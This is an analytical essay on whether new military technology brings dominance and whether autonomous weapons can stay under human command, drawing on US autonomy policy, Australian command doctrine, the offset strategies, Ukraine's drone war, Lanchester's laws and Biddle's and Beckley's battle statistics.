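# Does military technology bring dominance, and can autonomous weapons serve commanders without replacing them?

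## What exactly is being claimed about technology, dominance and command?

An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Navies have relied on simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) have since widened the range of jobs such weapons can do, and governments are reorganising around them. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs American forces in one region or one kind of operation. Two months after the announcement, the new command's planners issued a memo with near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term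 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The case for such weapons often joins a claim about history to a claim about who should be in charge. Written out, it has five steps:

1. Armed forces adopt new technology in order to dominate their opponents.
2. New technology has usually given them that dominance.
3. Autonomous weapons are the next technology of this kind.
4. They will bring dominance only if people keep control of them.
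5. So autonomous weapons should serve the commander and should not become the commander.

The evidence for armed forces' motives in adopting technology is what governments and officers wrote, ordered and paid for at the time. For example, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, set out in its January 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" and to turn the armed forces into an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). A memo like this is good evidence of what one government wants, but not of whether it will succeed.

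The claim that technology has usually delivered dominance is about cause and effect. Testing it takes a large number of wars, including defeats as well as victories, and some way to separate the effect of the weapons from that of the training, numbers and money of the people who used them. Officers themselves are cautious about this claim. *How Will Emerging Technological Revolutions Including Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Autonomous Systems*, an essay from a British staff course, states that commanders throughout history have looked for superior technology to gain an edge, but that such technology alone does not assure success. It cites the view that forces with inferior technology have won many conflicts in the past eighty years.

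Calling autonomous weapons the next such technology is a forecast based on history, so any errors in that history weaken the forecast. The step about control is also a claim about effect, but a conditional one. It implies that a force that keeps people in control will do better than one that does not, and the way to test this is to compare the two in exercises or in combat.

The conclusion is an obligation, but the word "should" appears nowhere above it, so the argument needs a further assumption. One candidate is that armed forces ought to do whatever brings dominance. Anyone who relies on that assumption must give up the conclusion if a machine turns out to command better than a person. Another candidate is that law or morality requires a human being to answer for killing in war, which would let its supporters keep the conclusion even if human command is less effective. The two groups agree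 for now, so it is easy to miss that their reasons differ.

### What dominance could mean

The word "dominance" covers at least four outcomes: destroying enemy forces, winning battles, winning the war, and achieving the political aim behind the war. Armies often achieve some of these without the others. Finland killed several times as many Soviet soldiers as it lost in the Winter War of 1939–40, but had to give up roughly a tenth of its territory. King Pyrrhus of Epirus beat Roman armies in 280 and 279 BC but failed to win his war in Italy, because he could not replace his dead as Rome could. The US-led coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 took Baghdad in three weeks and removed the government. It also aimed to rid Iraq of weapons that turned out not to exist and to leave a stable democracy, but within a few years Iraq was in civil war. Whether the coalition won the war depends partly on whether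 one counts the fighting after the government fell as part of it.

Military thinkers have long separated what a war is meant to achieve from how it is fought. Grounded Curiosity's *Five Elements of Campaigning*, an article for Australian planners, quotes the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that nobody in their senses should start a war without being clear about what they mean to achieve by it and how they mean to fight it. New weapons affect how a side fights much more directly than they affect what it achieves.

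The narrower term *force dominance* means the ability of one force to defeat another with acceptable losses in a given kind of fighting. It covers destroying enemy forces and winning battles, but not winning the war or achieving its political aim. The definition specifies the kind of fighting because an army that dominates in open desert may not dominate in a city.

Officers also sort decisions by level. The tactical level is the handling of forces within a battle. At the operational level, commanders arrange battles into a campaign. At the strategic level, governments and their senior officers use campaigns, together with diplomacy and money, for the purposes of the war. The last months of the First World War supply an example of each:

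- **Tactical.** Lieutenant General John Monash, planning the Australian attack on the French village of Hamel in mid-1918, had to settle whether tanks or infantry would lead.
- **Operational.** That summer the Allied supreme commander, Ferdinand Foch, chose to strike the German line with a series of limited offensives in different places instead of one deep thrust.
- **Strategic.** In November the Allied governments granted Germany an armistice when they could have fought on into Germany.

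A weapon that selects which of two aircraft to shoot at makes a tactical choice. If the aircraft it selects belongs to a neutral country, the consequences are strategic, whatever the command level of the officer who switched the weapon on.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets US policy. It defines such a system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The 2012 version had "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped "human", but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning hardly changed.

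The directive's distinction depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may still do much itself, including tracking, identifying and ranking possible targets, timing the shot and homing in. A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a certain model. So a pilot who designates four tanks for a missile has selected the targets, even if the missile finds its own way to them, while a commander who sends out weapons to attack any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, likewise states that the American categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

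The briefing also matches the categories to more popular terms. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody supervises the weapon after activation. The directive classes the last two arrangements as autonomous, which surprises people who assume that a supervised weapon isn't.

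A mine is the oldest example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. Once someone has laid and armed it, it attacks whatever sets it off. Arguably a pressure plate doesn't select a target, but the department avoids that question by excluding mines from the directive. A warship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, usually has a human on the loop. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming missile and the gun fires without waiting for an order, because a missile skimming the sea leaves the crew only seconds to react. The crew can still make it hold fire. The directive exempts such weapons from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons must pass, provided that they defend crewed vessels or bases and aim at objects, not people.

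Loitering munitions are harder to classify, because two of similar shape and size can fall on opposite sides of the American line. A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it. If an operator watches through its camera and picks the target, the human is in the loop. With Israel's Harpy, which homes in on the signals of enemy radars, the operator chooses only the area, and a radar that switches on there can become the target. The Congressional Research Service notes in a separate paper on the international talks that the manufacturer describes Harpy as fully autonomous, and some analysts agree.

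Other governments need not accept that line, and the US Congress's researchers report that no agreed international definition exists. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) treat autonomy as a spectrum in *Meaningful Human Command*. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the American definitions but keeping their basic structure. The American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a human in the loop, though many people remember it as doing so.

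### Command and control

The argument's fourth step is about control, but its conclusion is about the commander. In everyday use, people treat command and control as one idea, and soldiers abbreviate the phrase to C2. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), the official doctrine for Australian officers, distinguishes the two with unusual care.

Command, in that doctrine, is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. It has five elements: a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Responsibility covers the mission, the welfare of subordinates and the lawful conduct of operations. Authority is the legal right and power to direct people, and in Australia it runs from an Act of Parliament through the Chief of the Defence Force to each commander below. Accountability means answering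 for what happens, "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". Commanders may delegate tasks and authority, but they keep overall responsibility. The doctrine's example is a 2017 raid in Yemen that killed an American serviceman and, by the military's estimate, caused between four and twelve civilian casualties. General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command and had thousands of people between himself and the raiding party, told the Senate: "I accept the responsibility for this."

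Control is narrower than command. It is authority over part of what subordinates do, and it concerns how they carry out orders. The commander and staff send out direction, compare the reports that come back with the plan, and adjust. In debates about weapons, the word also implies an ability to step in and stop something. How tight control should be depends on the job. A landing under fire needs constant communication, while a submarine captain may receive orders and send reports only rarely, remaining fully under command with very little control from above.

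The *commander's intent* holds such a captain to the plan. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose, its method and the end state the commander wants. The Australian advice is to keep it to a few brief paragraphs, so that people can remember it and act on it when the plan no longer fits the facts. *Mission command* relies on this intent. The superior sets the intent and the limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Prescriptive command, at the other end of the range, uses detailed orders and requires strict compliance.

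In practice, commanders mix the two. At Hamel, Monash would have preferred to send the tanks first, but his subordinates wanted infantry to lead behind a moving artillery barrage, with tanks in support. He thought either plan would work and that they would fight better for their own, so he gave way. Once the attack began, he allowed no departures from the plan, and his troops took their objectives in 93 minutes. The Australian paper uses the battle to show that a commander can give freedom at one stage and withdraw it at the next. It also warns that mission command is never "set and forget", because the commander has to keep checking.

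This model attracts people who think about autonomous weapons because armies already accept it as a way to let subordinates act out of their commander's sight. Hepworth and colleagues propose extending it to machines under the name "meaningful human command".

### How a machine could replace a commander

"Replacing the commander" can mean three things. The mildest is that a machine carries out the attack, as a mine or a ship's gun in automatic mode does. But soldiers also carry out attacks, and we don't usually say that they have replaced their commander.

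A machine can also make the decision in effect, while a person keeps the formal power to approve it. For example, software ranks the targets, and an officer short of time accepts the top one. This can happen with a human in the loop and without any autonomous weapon, and it can happen far from the front line. One project in the US strategy of January 2026 is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, conclude that the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI reconfigures decision-making authority.

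Finally, a machine could hold the authority itself, giving lawful orders and answering for them. Australian doctrine rules this out. Command belongs to an individual, who may face removal, court martial or trial, and it "depends on actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology". The legal part of that position holds until legislators change the law. But the doctrine also asserts that machines cannot perform some of the actions command requires, and it gives no way to test this.

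In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, the columnist Joey Gagnard writes that "Autonomy does not replace the commander". Gagnard argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine and keep command, which consists of authority, responsibility and decision-making. The column offers no evidence for this. The claim is true almost by definition for authority and responsibility, since Gagnard assigns all responsibility for the mission to the commander from the outset, but whether the commander keeps decision-making depends on the order and on what the commander knows. One of the column's sample orders, meant for high-intensity fighting with no civilians present, is to identify and destroy targets in a defined area. The commander who gives that order chooses the place and accepts the risk, but the machine chooses every target. The commander may well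 have made the decision that matters if they know what is in the area and how the weapon tells a tank from a tractor. Without knowing either, they take responsibility for decisions that the machine made.

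## Do armed forces adopt new weapons in order to dominate?

The argument's first step concerns only why armed forces adopt new weapons. Their motives are hard to determine because ministers and officers tend to describe a purchase in whatever way will get it funded. A better test is to work out what armed forces would buy, and when, under each possible motive, and compare that with their actual purchases.

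Five motives come up repeatedly in writing on military technology, and each should leave different traces:

- A force that seeks superiority should invest while it is already ahead, and should have little interest in weapons that only bring it level.
- A force that fears falling behind should move after a rival does, and slow down when the rival slows down.
- A force that imitates should copy the armies it admires, even where their equipment doesn't suit it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the Irish Army after independence.
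- A force short of soldiers, money or ammunition should adopt whatever replaces the missing thing, and should still want the older weapon when it can get it.
- Services and manufacturers that look after their own interests should welcome weapons that bring them budgets and status, and resist those that make their skills worth less.

The motives of staying ahead and not falling behind overlap. For the strongest power in the world, they produce the same policy, so we can't tell from its purchases alone which motive led to them.

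### The American offset strategies

The United States offers the strongest evidence that armed forces adopt new weapons in order to dominate. By the Pentagon's count, it has pursued an *offset strategy* three times since 1945. Such a strategy uses a strength in one area, usually technology, to make up for an opponent's advantage in another.

In the early 1950s, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main allies, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021). President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, and the European allies would not or could not pay for it. His administration relied instead on nuclear weapons, for the battlefield and for striking the Soviet Union itself, so that a smaller army could deter an invasion.

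By the mid-1970s, the Soviet nuclear arsenal had grown so large that America's threat of massive retaliation was hard to believe. The Arab–Israeli war of 1973 had also shown how quickly modern weapons could destroy tanks. In the second offset, the Americans developed precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft, which they hoped could hit the Soviet forces waiting behind the first wave of an attack. William Perry, who helped to design the offset as the Pentagon's head of research, wrote that it was meant to multiply the effectiveness of outnumbered troops, as well as to produce better weapons than the Soviets had. The strategist Andrew Marshall saw another benefit, that the Soviets might strain their economy trying to keep up.

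Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset in November 2014, and his deputy, Robert Work, was its main advocate. China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defences that made it harder for American forces to reach a war in Asia or Europe. Work looked for an answer mainly in AI and autonomous systems. Hagel's aim was "continued US military dominance", in the words of The Jerusalem Post's *Hagel announces push to boost US military's technological edge*, but he warned that America's edge was eroding.

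Dominance was an open aim of the third offset, though fear of losing a lead also motivated it. The first two offsets started from a disadvantage in numbers. Eisenhower wanted to deter an invasion without paying for a bigger army, and a shortage of money explains his choice at least as well as a wish to dominate does.

The campaign for the third offset also helped create the story of three offsets. Nobody called Eisenhower's policy an offset at the time. Harold Brown, the defence secretary who launched the second, did use the word, and in *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) counted 15 uses in one annual report to Congress. But Gentile and colleagues found that Work's team knowingly used the history to win support inside the Pentagon. The sequence is therefore weak evidence that the United States has long turned to technology in order to dominate.

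Armed forces also pursued narrower interests. In 1956 the US Army began reorganising each infantry division into five "battle groups" so that it could survive on a nuclear battlefield. General Maxwell Taylor, the army's chief of staff, pushed this "Pentomic" design to give the army a role in a nuclear war. The design relied on equipment the army did not yet have and left commanders with too many units to direct at once. The army had abandoned it by the early 1960s.

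### Ukraine's shortages

Ukraine turned to drones for different reasons. Its forces had flown them for reconnaissance since 2014. According to the Warsaw research centre OSW (2025), Kyiv made them a priority after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 to counter Russian superiority in armoured vehicles and aircraft, and they often made up for shortages of artillery shells and air defences. Ukraine was also short of soldiers. CEPA's *Russia Assails Ukraine's Drone Wall* describes recruitment too low to sustain armed forces of about a million, and Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that machines increasingly hold the front line.

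Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of one type alone, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

*NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes Ukraine's switch to drones as much to necessity as to preference. It reports that many Ukrainian commanders still prize guided anti-tank missiles and artillery, which respond faster than FPV drones and stop vehicles more reliably. FPV drones are far easier to get, and they suit the slow wearing down of an enemy.

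But armed forces can come to prefer weapons they first adopted because of a shortage. Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that in September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, credited drones with more than 95% of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots".

Rich countries at peace run short of soldiers too. The US armed forces missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000 people, and the British Army has shrunk from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) links these shortages to a growing reliance on unmanned weapons, including Replicator, a 2023 Pentagon programme to field tens of thousands of drones. Recruiting is at most part of the reason for Replicator, since officials presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. But any country that has money and lacks recruits has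 an incentive to use unmanned weapons. Horowitz puts Australia, Canada and much of Europe in this group.

### Who is able to adopt

Armed forces may want a weapon but be unable to get it or use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that two requirements determine who adopts a military innovation. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*.

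One requirement for adopting an innovation is money. The amount needed, called "financial intensity", rises with the price of each unit and falls if civilian companies already make the technology for their own customers. The other requirement is "organisational capital", the capacity to make the changes that adoption involves. A force may have to change whom it recruits, how it trains them, whom it promotes, and what it sees as its main job.

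According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little organisational change, and they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers require both money and organisational change, so most navies stopped competing, sided with the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers. Suicide bombing is cheap but kills a group's trained members, which is hard for an established organisation to accept. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

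The theory's weak point is how it measures an organization's ability to change. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to estimate how rigid it was, but critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum, argue that size would be a better guide. The theory also risks being circular, because the clearest sign that a force can change is that it has already done so.

Britain's Royal Navy shows how a service can hold back a useful weapon it invented. It built the first true aircraft carrier in 1918. But it was the world's best battleship navy, and it valued the carrier's aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could strike on its own. Horowitz blames the Royal Navy's commitment to the battleship. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the Royal Air Force,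 which had its own priorities, controlled most of the navy's aircraft until 1939.

Whether armed forces adopt a weapon is an unreliable guide to their motives. The Soviet navy tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, while the Royal Navy had carriers for years before it wanted the capabilities they offered.

### Does constraint speed adoption?

Ruzic (2026) asks similar questions about military AI in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article in the US Army War College's journal. American programmes prioritise accuracy, reliability and compliance with rules, and typically take five to ten years. Russian engineers learn from combat, modifying the Lancet, a loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000, within weeks of its operators reporting a problem. China has permanent channels for moving commercial AI into military use, and its government sets technical standards for both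 commercial and military AI.

Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that no country could copy in peacetime. Ukrainian volunteers raise money within days for a unit's particular needs. The state-backed programme Brave1 gets commercial technology into combat within weeks, and software developers work close to the units that use their products.

The article's main claim is that constraint speeds adoption. On this account, sanctions forced Russia to choose speed and low cost over polish, while American wealth let the Pentagon avoid the choice. Ruzic adds that constraint helps when it makes a force set priorities, but scarcity can also degrade a force if it cuts off essential technology or talent.

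The qualification makes the claim hard to test, because it may be possible to tell which kind of constraint a country faced only after seeing how it did. The comparison includes no constrained force that failed to adapt, and war could explain how quickly Russia and Ukraine adapted about as well as constraint does. Ruzic also describes China as moving quickly with plentiful resources, though that part of the argument rests on outward signs because Chinese institutions are opaque. Russia was only partly constrained, since its Lancet drones contain smuggled Western electronics.

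President Vladimir Putin plainly expressed a wish to dominate when he declared in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. But if Ruzic is right, sanctions and the daily needs of a war drove the Lancet's rapid improvement.

### A command built around a technology

The United States plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command to adopt drones and robots faster. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in the speech announcing it, called for "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come". He also presented the command as a lesson from Ukraine, whose advantage he attributed to a system for adapting quickly rather than to any one type of drone. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

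In his speech, Hegseth also launched a project on the future of warfare, whose directors include Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey of the arms company Anduril. Both companies sell to the Pentagon. At a SpaceX site in Texas, where Musk also spoke, Hegseth complained that consolidation among arms makers kept new firms from winning business, according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*. These firms stand to benefit from the decision, but the evidence here doesn't prove that industry shaped it.

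Much of the plan is about organisation, as adoption-capacity theory would predict. The November 2026 memo that Vincent obtained gave the planners until December 4 to direct the services on career fields for robotics. They are to consult Congress by the end of the year on the command's powers, including authority to buy equipment, and nominate a commander by January 7. The command should start operating by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in the memo that without it the defence secretary could delegate powers he already has.

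Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A separate headquarters may bypass officers who see drones as a threat to their careers. It could also let the services treat drones as somebody else's job.

The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415. In Hegseth's account, an outnumbered English army beat the French there with a new technology, the longbow. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. The longbow also wasn't new, since English archers had helped to defeat a French army with it at Crécy in 1346.

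### From motive to effect

Armed forces sometimes adopt new weapons in order to dominate, and the Pentagon has openly declared that aim since 2014. More often, they adopt a weapon to make up for something they lack or fear losing. Ukraine was trying to survive, Eisenhower to save money, and Taylor to keep the army relevant.

Even a sincere wish to dominate shows only that the buyers expected the weapon to work. Two rivals may buy the same weapon to dominate each other, but they cannot both succeed. The second offset never faced the Soviet attack it was designed to stop, and according to an article in War on the Rocks, it is unclear whether it would have succeeded. American forces used its weapons to great effect against Iraq in 1991, but Iraq was a much weaker opponent than the Soviet Union.

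New weapons sometimes have nearly the opposite of their intended effect. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so powerful that it made every other battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own. Germany had a smaller old fleet to replace, so it now had some hope of catching up. It then spent heavily on battleships that, as Hasik notes, mostly stayed in port during the First World War, and it underinvested in submarines, which would have been the real offset to British sea power.

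## Does the side with better technology win more often?

The argument's second step is that new technology has usually brought dominance. The best-known model of how a better weapon could win a battle comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it during the First World War.

### Lanchester's square law

Suppose that two forces, A and B, are shooting at each other, and that every unit can see and hit any enemy unit. Let *A* and *B* stand for the number of units each side has left. Let *a* be the rate at which one A unit destroys B units, and *b* the rate at which one B unit destroys A units. Each side then loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

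dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² and bB² shrink at the same rate, 2abAB, so the difference between them, aA² − bB², stays constant until one side is gone. A wins if the difference is positive, and B wins if it is negative. This is called the *square law*. Weapon quality enters the formula only once, but numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and can also lose more units before it runs out.

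If each A unit is four times as lethal as each B unit (a = 4, b = 1), a force of 1,000 A units has a strength of 4 × 1,000², or 4 million. A force of 2,000 B units has a strength of 2,000², which is also 4 million, so the two sides destroy each other. If B has only 1,500 units, its strength is 2.25 million and A wins. The difference of 1.75 million stays constant during the fight, so when B reaches zero, 4A² = 1.75 million and A has about 661 units left.

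Now suppose B's 1,500 units spread out and take cover, so that each A unit destroys them at a quarter of the earlier rate. A's weapons have not changed, but *a* has fallen from 4 to 1. A's strength is now 1 million against B's 2.25 million, and B wins with about 1,118 units left.

The law also implies that a force outnumbered two to one needs weapons four times as lethal as its opponent's to break even, and a force outnumbered three to one needs weapons nine times as lethal. The United States and its main allies were outnumbered roughly three to one on the ground in the early 1950s.

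Lanchester used a different law for cases where both sides fire blindly into the area where they think the enemy is. Losses then depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters. Quality counts as much as numbers, and a force outnumbered two to one needs weapons only twice as lethal to match its enemy. So troops who hide can change which law applies, as well as the value of *a*.

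It is doubtful that real battles fit any of this well. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), nobody has found evidence that validates Lanchester's theory or the old rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender. Lanchester's equations still help show that a weapon's lethality depends partly on what its targets do.

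### Biddle and the modern system

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle built a theory of land warfare on that dependence. In *Military Power* (Biddle 2006, first published in 2004), he argues that most explanations of victory consider the wrong factors or too few of them.

According to the Dupuy Institute's summary, Biddle sorted earlier explanations of victory into three groups. The first explains victory by numbers, meaning soldiers, population, industrial output or money. The second explains it by technology, either because one side has better weapons or because the weapons of the period favour attackers or defenders whoever owns them, as people often say of the tank and the machine gun. The third explains it by *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics by which a force uses its people and weapons. Mathematical modellers of combat tend to leave force employment out or hold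 it constant because they believe they can't measure it.

In Biddle's account, firepower had become so lethal by 1914 that it was suicidal for massed troops to cross open ground. Later weapons mainly increased the distance at which this was true. By 1918 the armies in France had found ways to move under fire and survive, which Biddle collectively calls the *modern system*.

In a modern-system attack, small groups choose their own routes forward from cover to cover while other troops suppress the defenders, firing to keep their heads down. Infantry, artillery and tanks work together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. On a larger scale, a defender spreads its positions over a deep area and keeps reserves behind them to meet a breakthrough. An attacker holds quiet parts of the front thinly so it can concentrate troops where it wants to break through.

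All of this is hard because soldiers who scatter to survive are harder to direct. Junior leaders must make their own decisions and need the training to make good ones. Some governments don't want such officers. A ruler who fears a coup may rotate commanders often, promote the loyal over the able and stop units from talking to one another, which makes the modern system harder to learn.

If Biddle is right, the value of better technology depends heavily on whether the opponent has mastered the modern system. New weapons change the outcome surprisingly little against an army that has, while every improvement in range and lethality worsens the defeat of one that hasn't. A large army also benefits less from its numbers if it stays exposed, because it may not survive long enough to use them. An average over all wars would therefore mix cases where technology mattered enormously with cases where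 it hardly mattered.

Biddle tested the theory in several ways because each method has weaknesses. Two of the case studies were battles in which the weapons of the period seemed to favour the side that did worse. In March 1918, German troops with very few tanks broke through British trenches protected by machine guns and artillery. In July 1944, British tanks attacked in Normandy after a huge aerial bombardment, but a deep German defence stopped them. Biddle cautions that such a small sample can't prove the theory or disprove its rivals, though these were hard cases for the theory.

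Biddle also simulated a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War using Janus, a Defense Department combat model. In seven versions, he changed the technology or the tactics and held everything else constant, which no historian can do with a real battle. Biddle reports that the results supported the new theory over explanations based on weapons and numbers alone. But the results also depend on the programmers' assumptions about how combat works.

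Biddle's theory covers organised armies fighting for territory on land. He leaves out guerrilla war, war at sea, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the bombing of civilians. By his count, 40 of the 46 wars between states in the twentieth century fit within those limits. The theory's lessons may not apply to surface fleets, which have much less to hide behind than infantry do.

### Do measures of power predict who wins?

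*Military Power* is best known for its claim that standard measures of military capability predict outcomes no better than coin flips. The most widely used of these measures, the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), combines a country's shares of military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. *The Balance of Power and War* describes other measures, such as the economic output left after a population meets its basic needs, but researchers use them much less.

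To test the claim, researchers check which side in each past war scored higher on the chosen measure and whether that side won. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley, 2010) reports that, by the counts of Biddle and others, the materially weaker side has won about half of all modern wars, so material strength predicts the winner about as well as a coin flip.

Later work gives this some support. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested the usual ratio of two countries' capabilities as a predictor, and PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* summarises their finding as "no better than random guesses". But Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a better predictor from the same sources of data, so the figures did contain useful information, much of which was lost in the usual ratio.

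Other researchers dispute the coin-flip claim. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, compared military capability, wealth and democracy as predictors of victory in wars between states. They found that states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win, whether or not they were also richer or more democratic. Researchers may disagree partly because they include different wars and differ in how they treat wars that neither side won, which some drop and others count as a separate outcome.

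Even if the coin-flip claim is right, it has limited bearing on technology, because none of CINC's six components measures weapons. A country can score highly with a large population and a lot of steel. Nineteenth-century China had a vast population but lost to smaller countries with better ships and guns.

Measures of military power that are closer to measuring technology seem to predict outcomes better. Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, rates every country from 1865 to 2019 mainly by its armaments, including major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. This measure predicts the outcomes of wars better than broader measures of national resources. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, still measures resources but subtracts what a country must spend on policing, protecting and serving its own people. This lowers the scores of poor, populous countries,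 and the resulting measure predicts the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately.

These results favour the view that weapons and wealth matter, but they don't show that weapons cause the victories. A country with many advanced weapons usually also has better schools, richer allies and more money to keep fighting.

### Which armies lose fewer soldiers?

Winning a war is a poor measure of how well an army fights. The Soviet Union in 1940 and the United States in 1991 both count as winners, but the Soviets lost more than five soldiers for each Finn, while the Americans lost fewer than three for every hundred Iraqis. The *loss-exchange ratio* is the casualties a side suffers divided by the casualties it inflicts, so a lower ratio is better. It comes closer than victory does to measuring force dominance, though it leaves out whether the army took or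 held any ground.

Biddle and Long used this ratio in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* to ask why democracies seem to fight well. They took 381 battles since 1900, 223 of them with complete figures, from a database that the Dupuy Institute's predecessor had compiled for the US Army. For each battle, they divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's and looked for factors associated with a better or worse result.

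The first calculation used the attacker's share of the troops, the prevalence of tanks, artillery and ground-attack aircraft, and how democratic the attacker was relative to the defender. Together these accounted for only 4% of the variation in results, measured as the logarithm of the ratio so that a few very lopsided battles wouldn't dominate. More democratic attackers did better, but none of the measures of troops and weapons made a statistically clear difference.

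Biddle and Long then added three characteristics of each country. They measured human capital by average years of schooling, relations between soldiers and politicians by the number of coups in the five years before the war, and culture, very roughly, by the most common religion. The share of the variation they could explain rose to 42%. Attackers from better-educated countries lost fewer soldiers for each defender lost, while attackers from countries with more coups than their opponents lost more. Democracy now seemed to be a slight handicap, which suggests that democracies had done well because of things that often accompany democracy.

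The finding about numbers fits poorly with Lanchester's square law, which predicts that a larger force will lose fewer units for each enemy unit it destroys, if the weapons are equally good. In these battles, attackers with a larger share of the troops had slightly worse loss ratios, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The study's weak results for tanks and aircraft don't show that weapons don't matter, mainly because of what it measured. Its figure for tanks is the total number of tanks on both sides divided by the total number of troops. This can be used to test whether battles with many tanks favour the attacker, but not whether the side with better tanks, or even more of them, has an advantage. The database also doesn't record which models the armies used.

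The data also contain many errors. When Biddle and Long checked 33 entries against official histories, they found six that were wrong by 20% or more and corrected them. They argue that the remaining errors probably don't create false relationships but do make real ones harder to find. If they are right, the result for schooling deserves more trust than the lack of a result for aircraft.

The results for culture need the most caution. The two strongest came from American attacks on Japanese or North Korean forces and Israeli attacks on Arab forces. Something about those pairs of opponents made a large difference, as Biddle and Long acknowledge, but it may have had little to do with religion.

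### Wealth as an alternative explanation

Michael Beckley, another political scientist, noticed that every country in those favourable pairings was much richer than its opponents. He repeated the calculation for the same 223 battles, adding the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per person. In the table of main results, a negative number means that an attacker with more of the characteristic lost fewer soldiers for each defender lost, and an asterisk marks a result unlikely to be due to chance.

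| Characteristic of the attacker, relative to the defender | Biddle and Long's calculation | With income per person added |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | not included | −1.89* |
| Years of schooling | −1.13* | −0.26 |
| American attack on Japan or North Korea | −1.18* | −0.37 |
| Israeli attack on Arab forces | −0.78* | −0.18 |
| Democracy | 0.36* | 0.72* |
| Share of the variation accounted for | 42% | 46% |

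Once Beckley accounted for income, the effects of schooling and of the two cultural pairings shrank by more than two thirds and were no longer statistically significant. Coups were still associated with worse results. The link between income and better ratios also appeared in a separate set of wars between pairs of countries from 1898 to 1987, so it doesn't depend entirely on the army's database.

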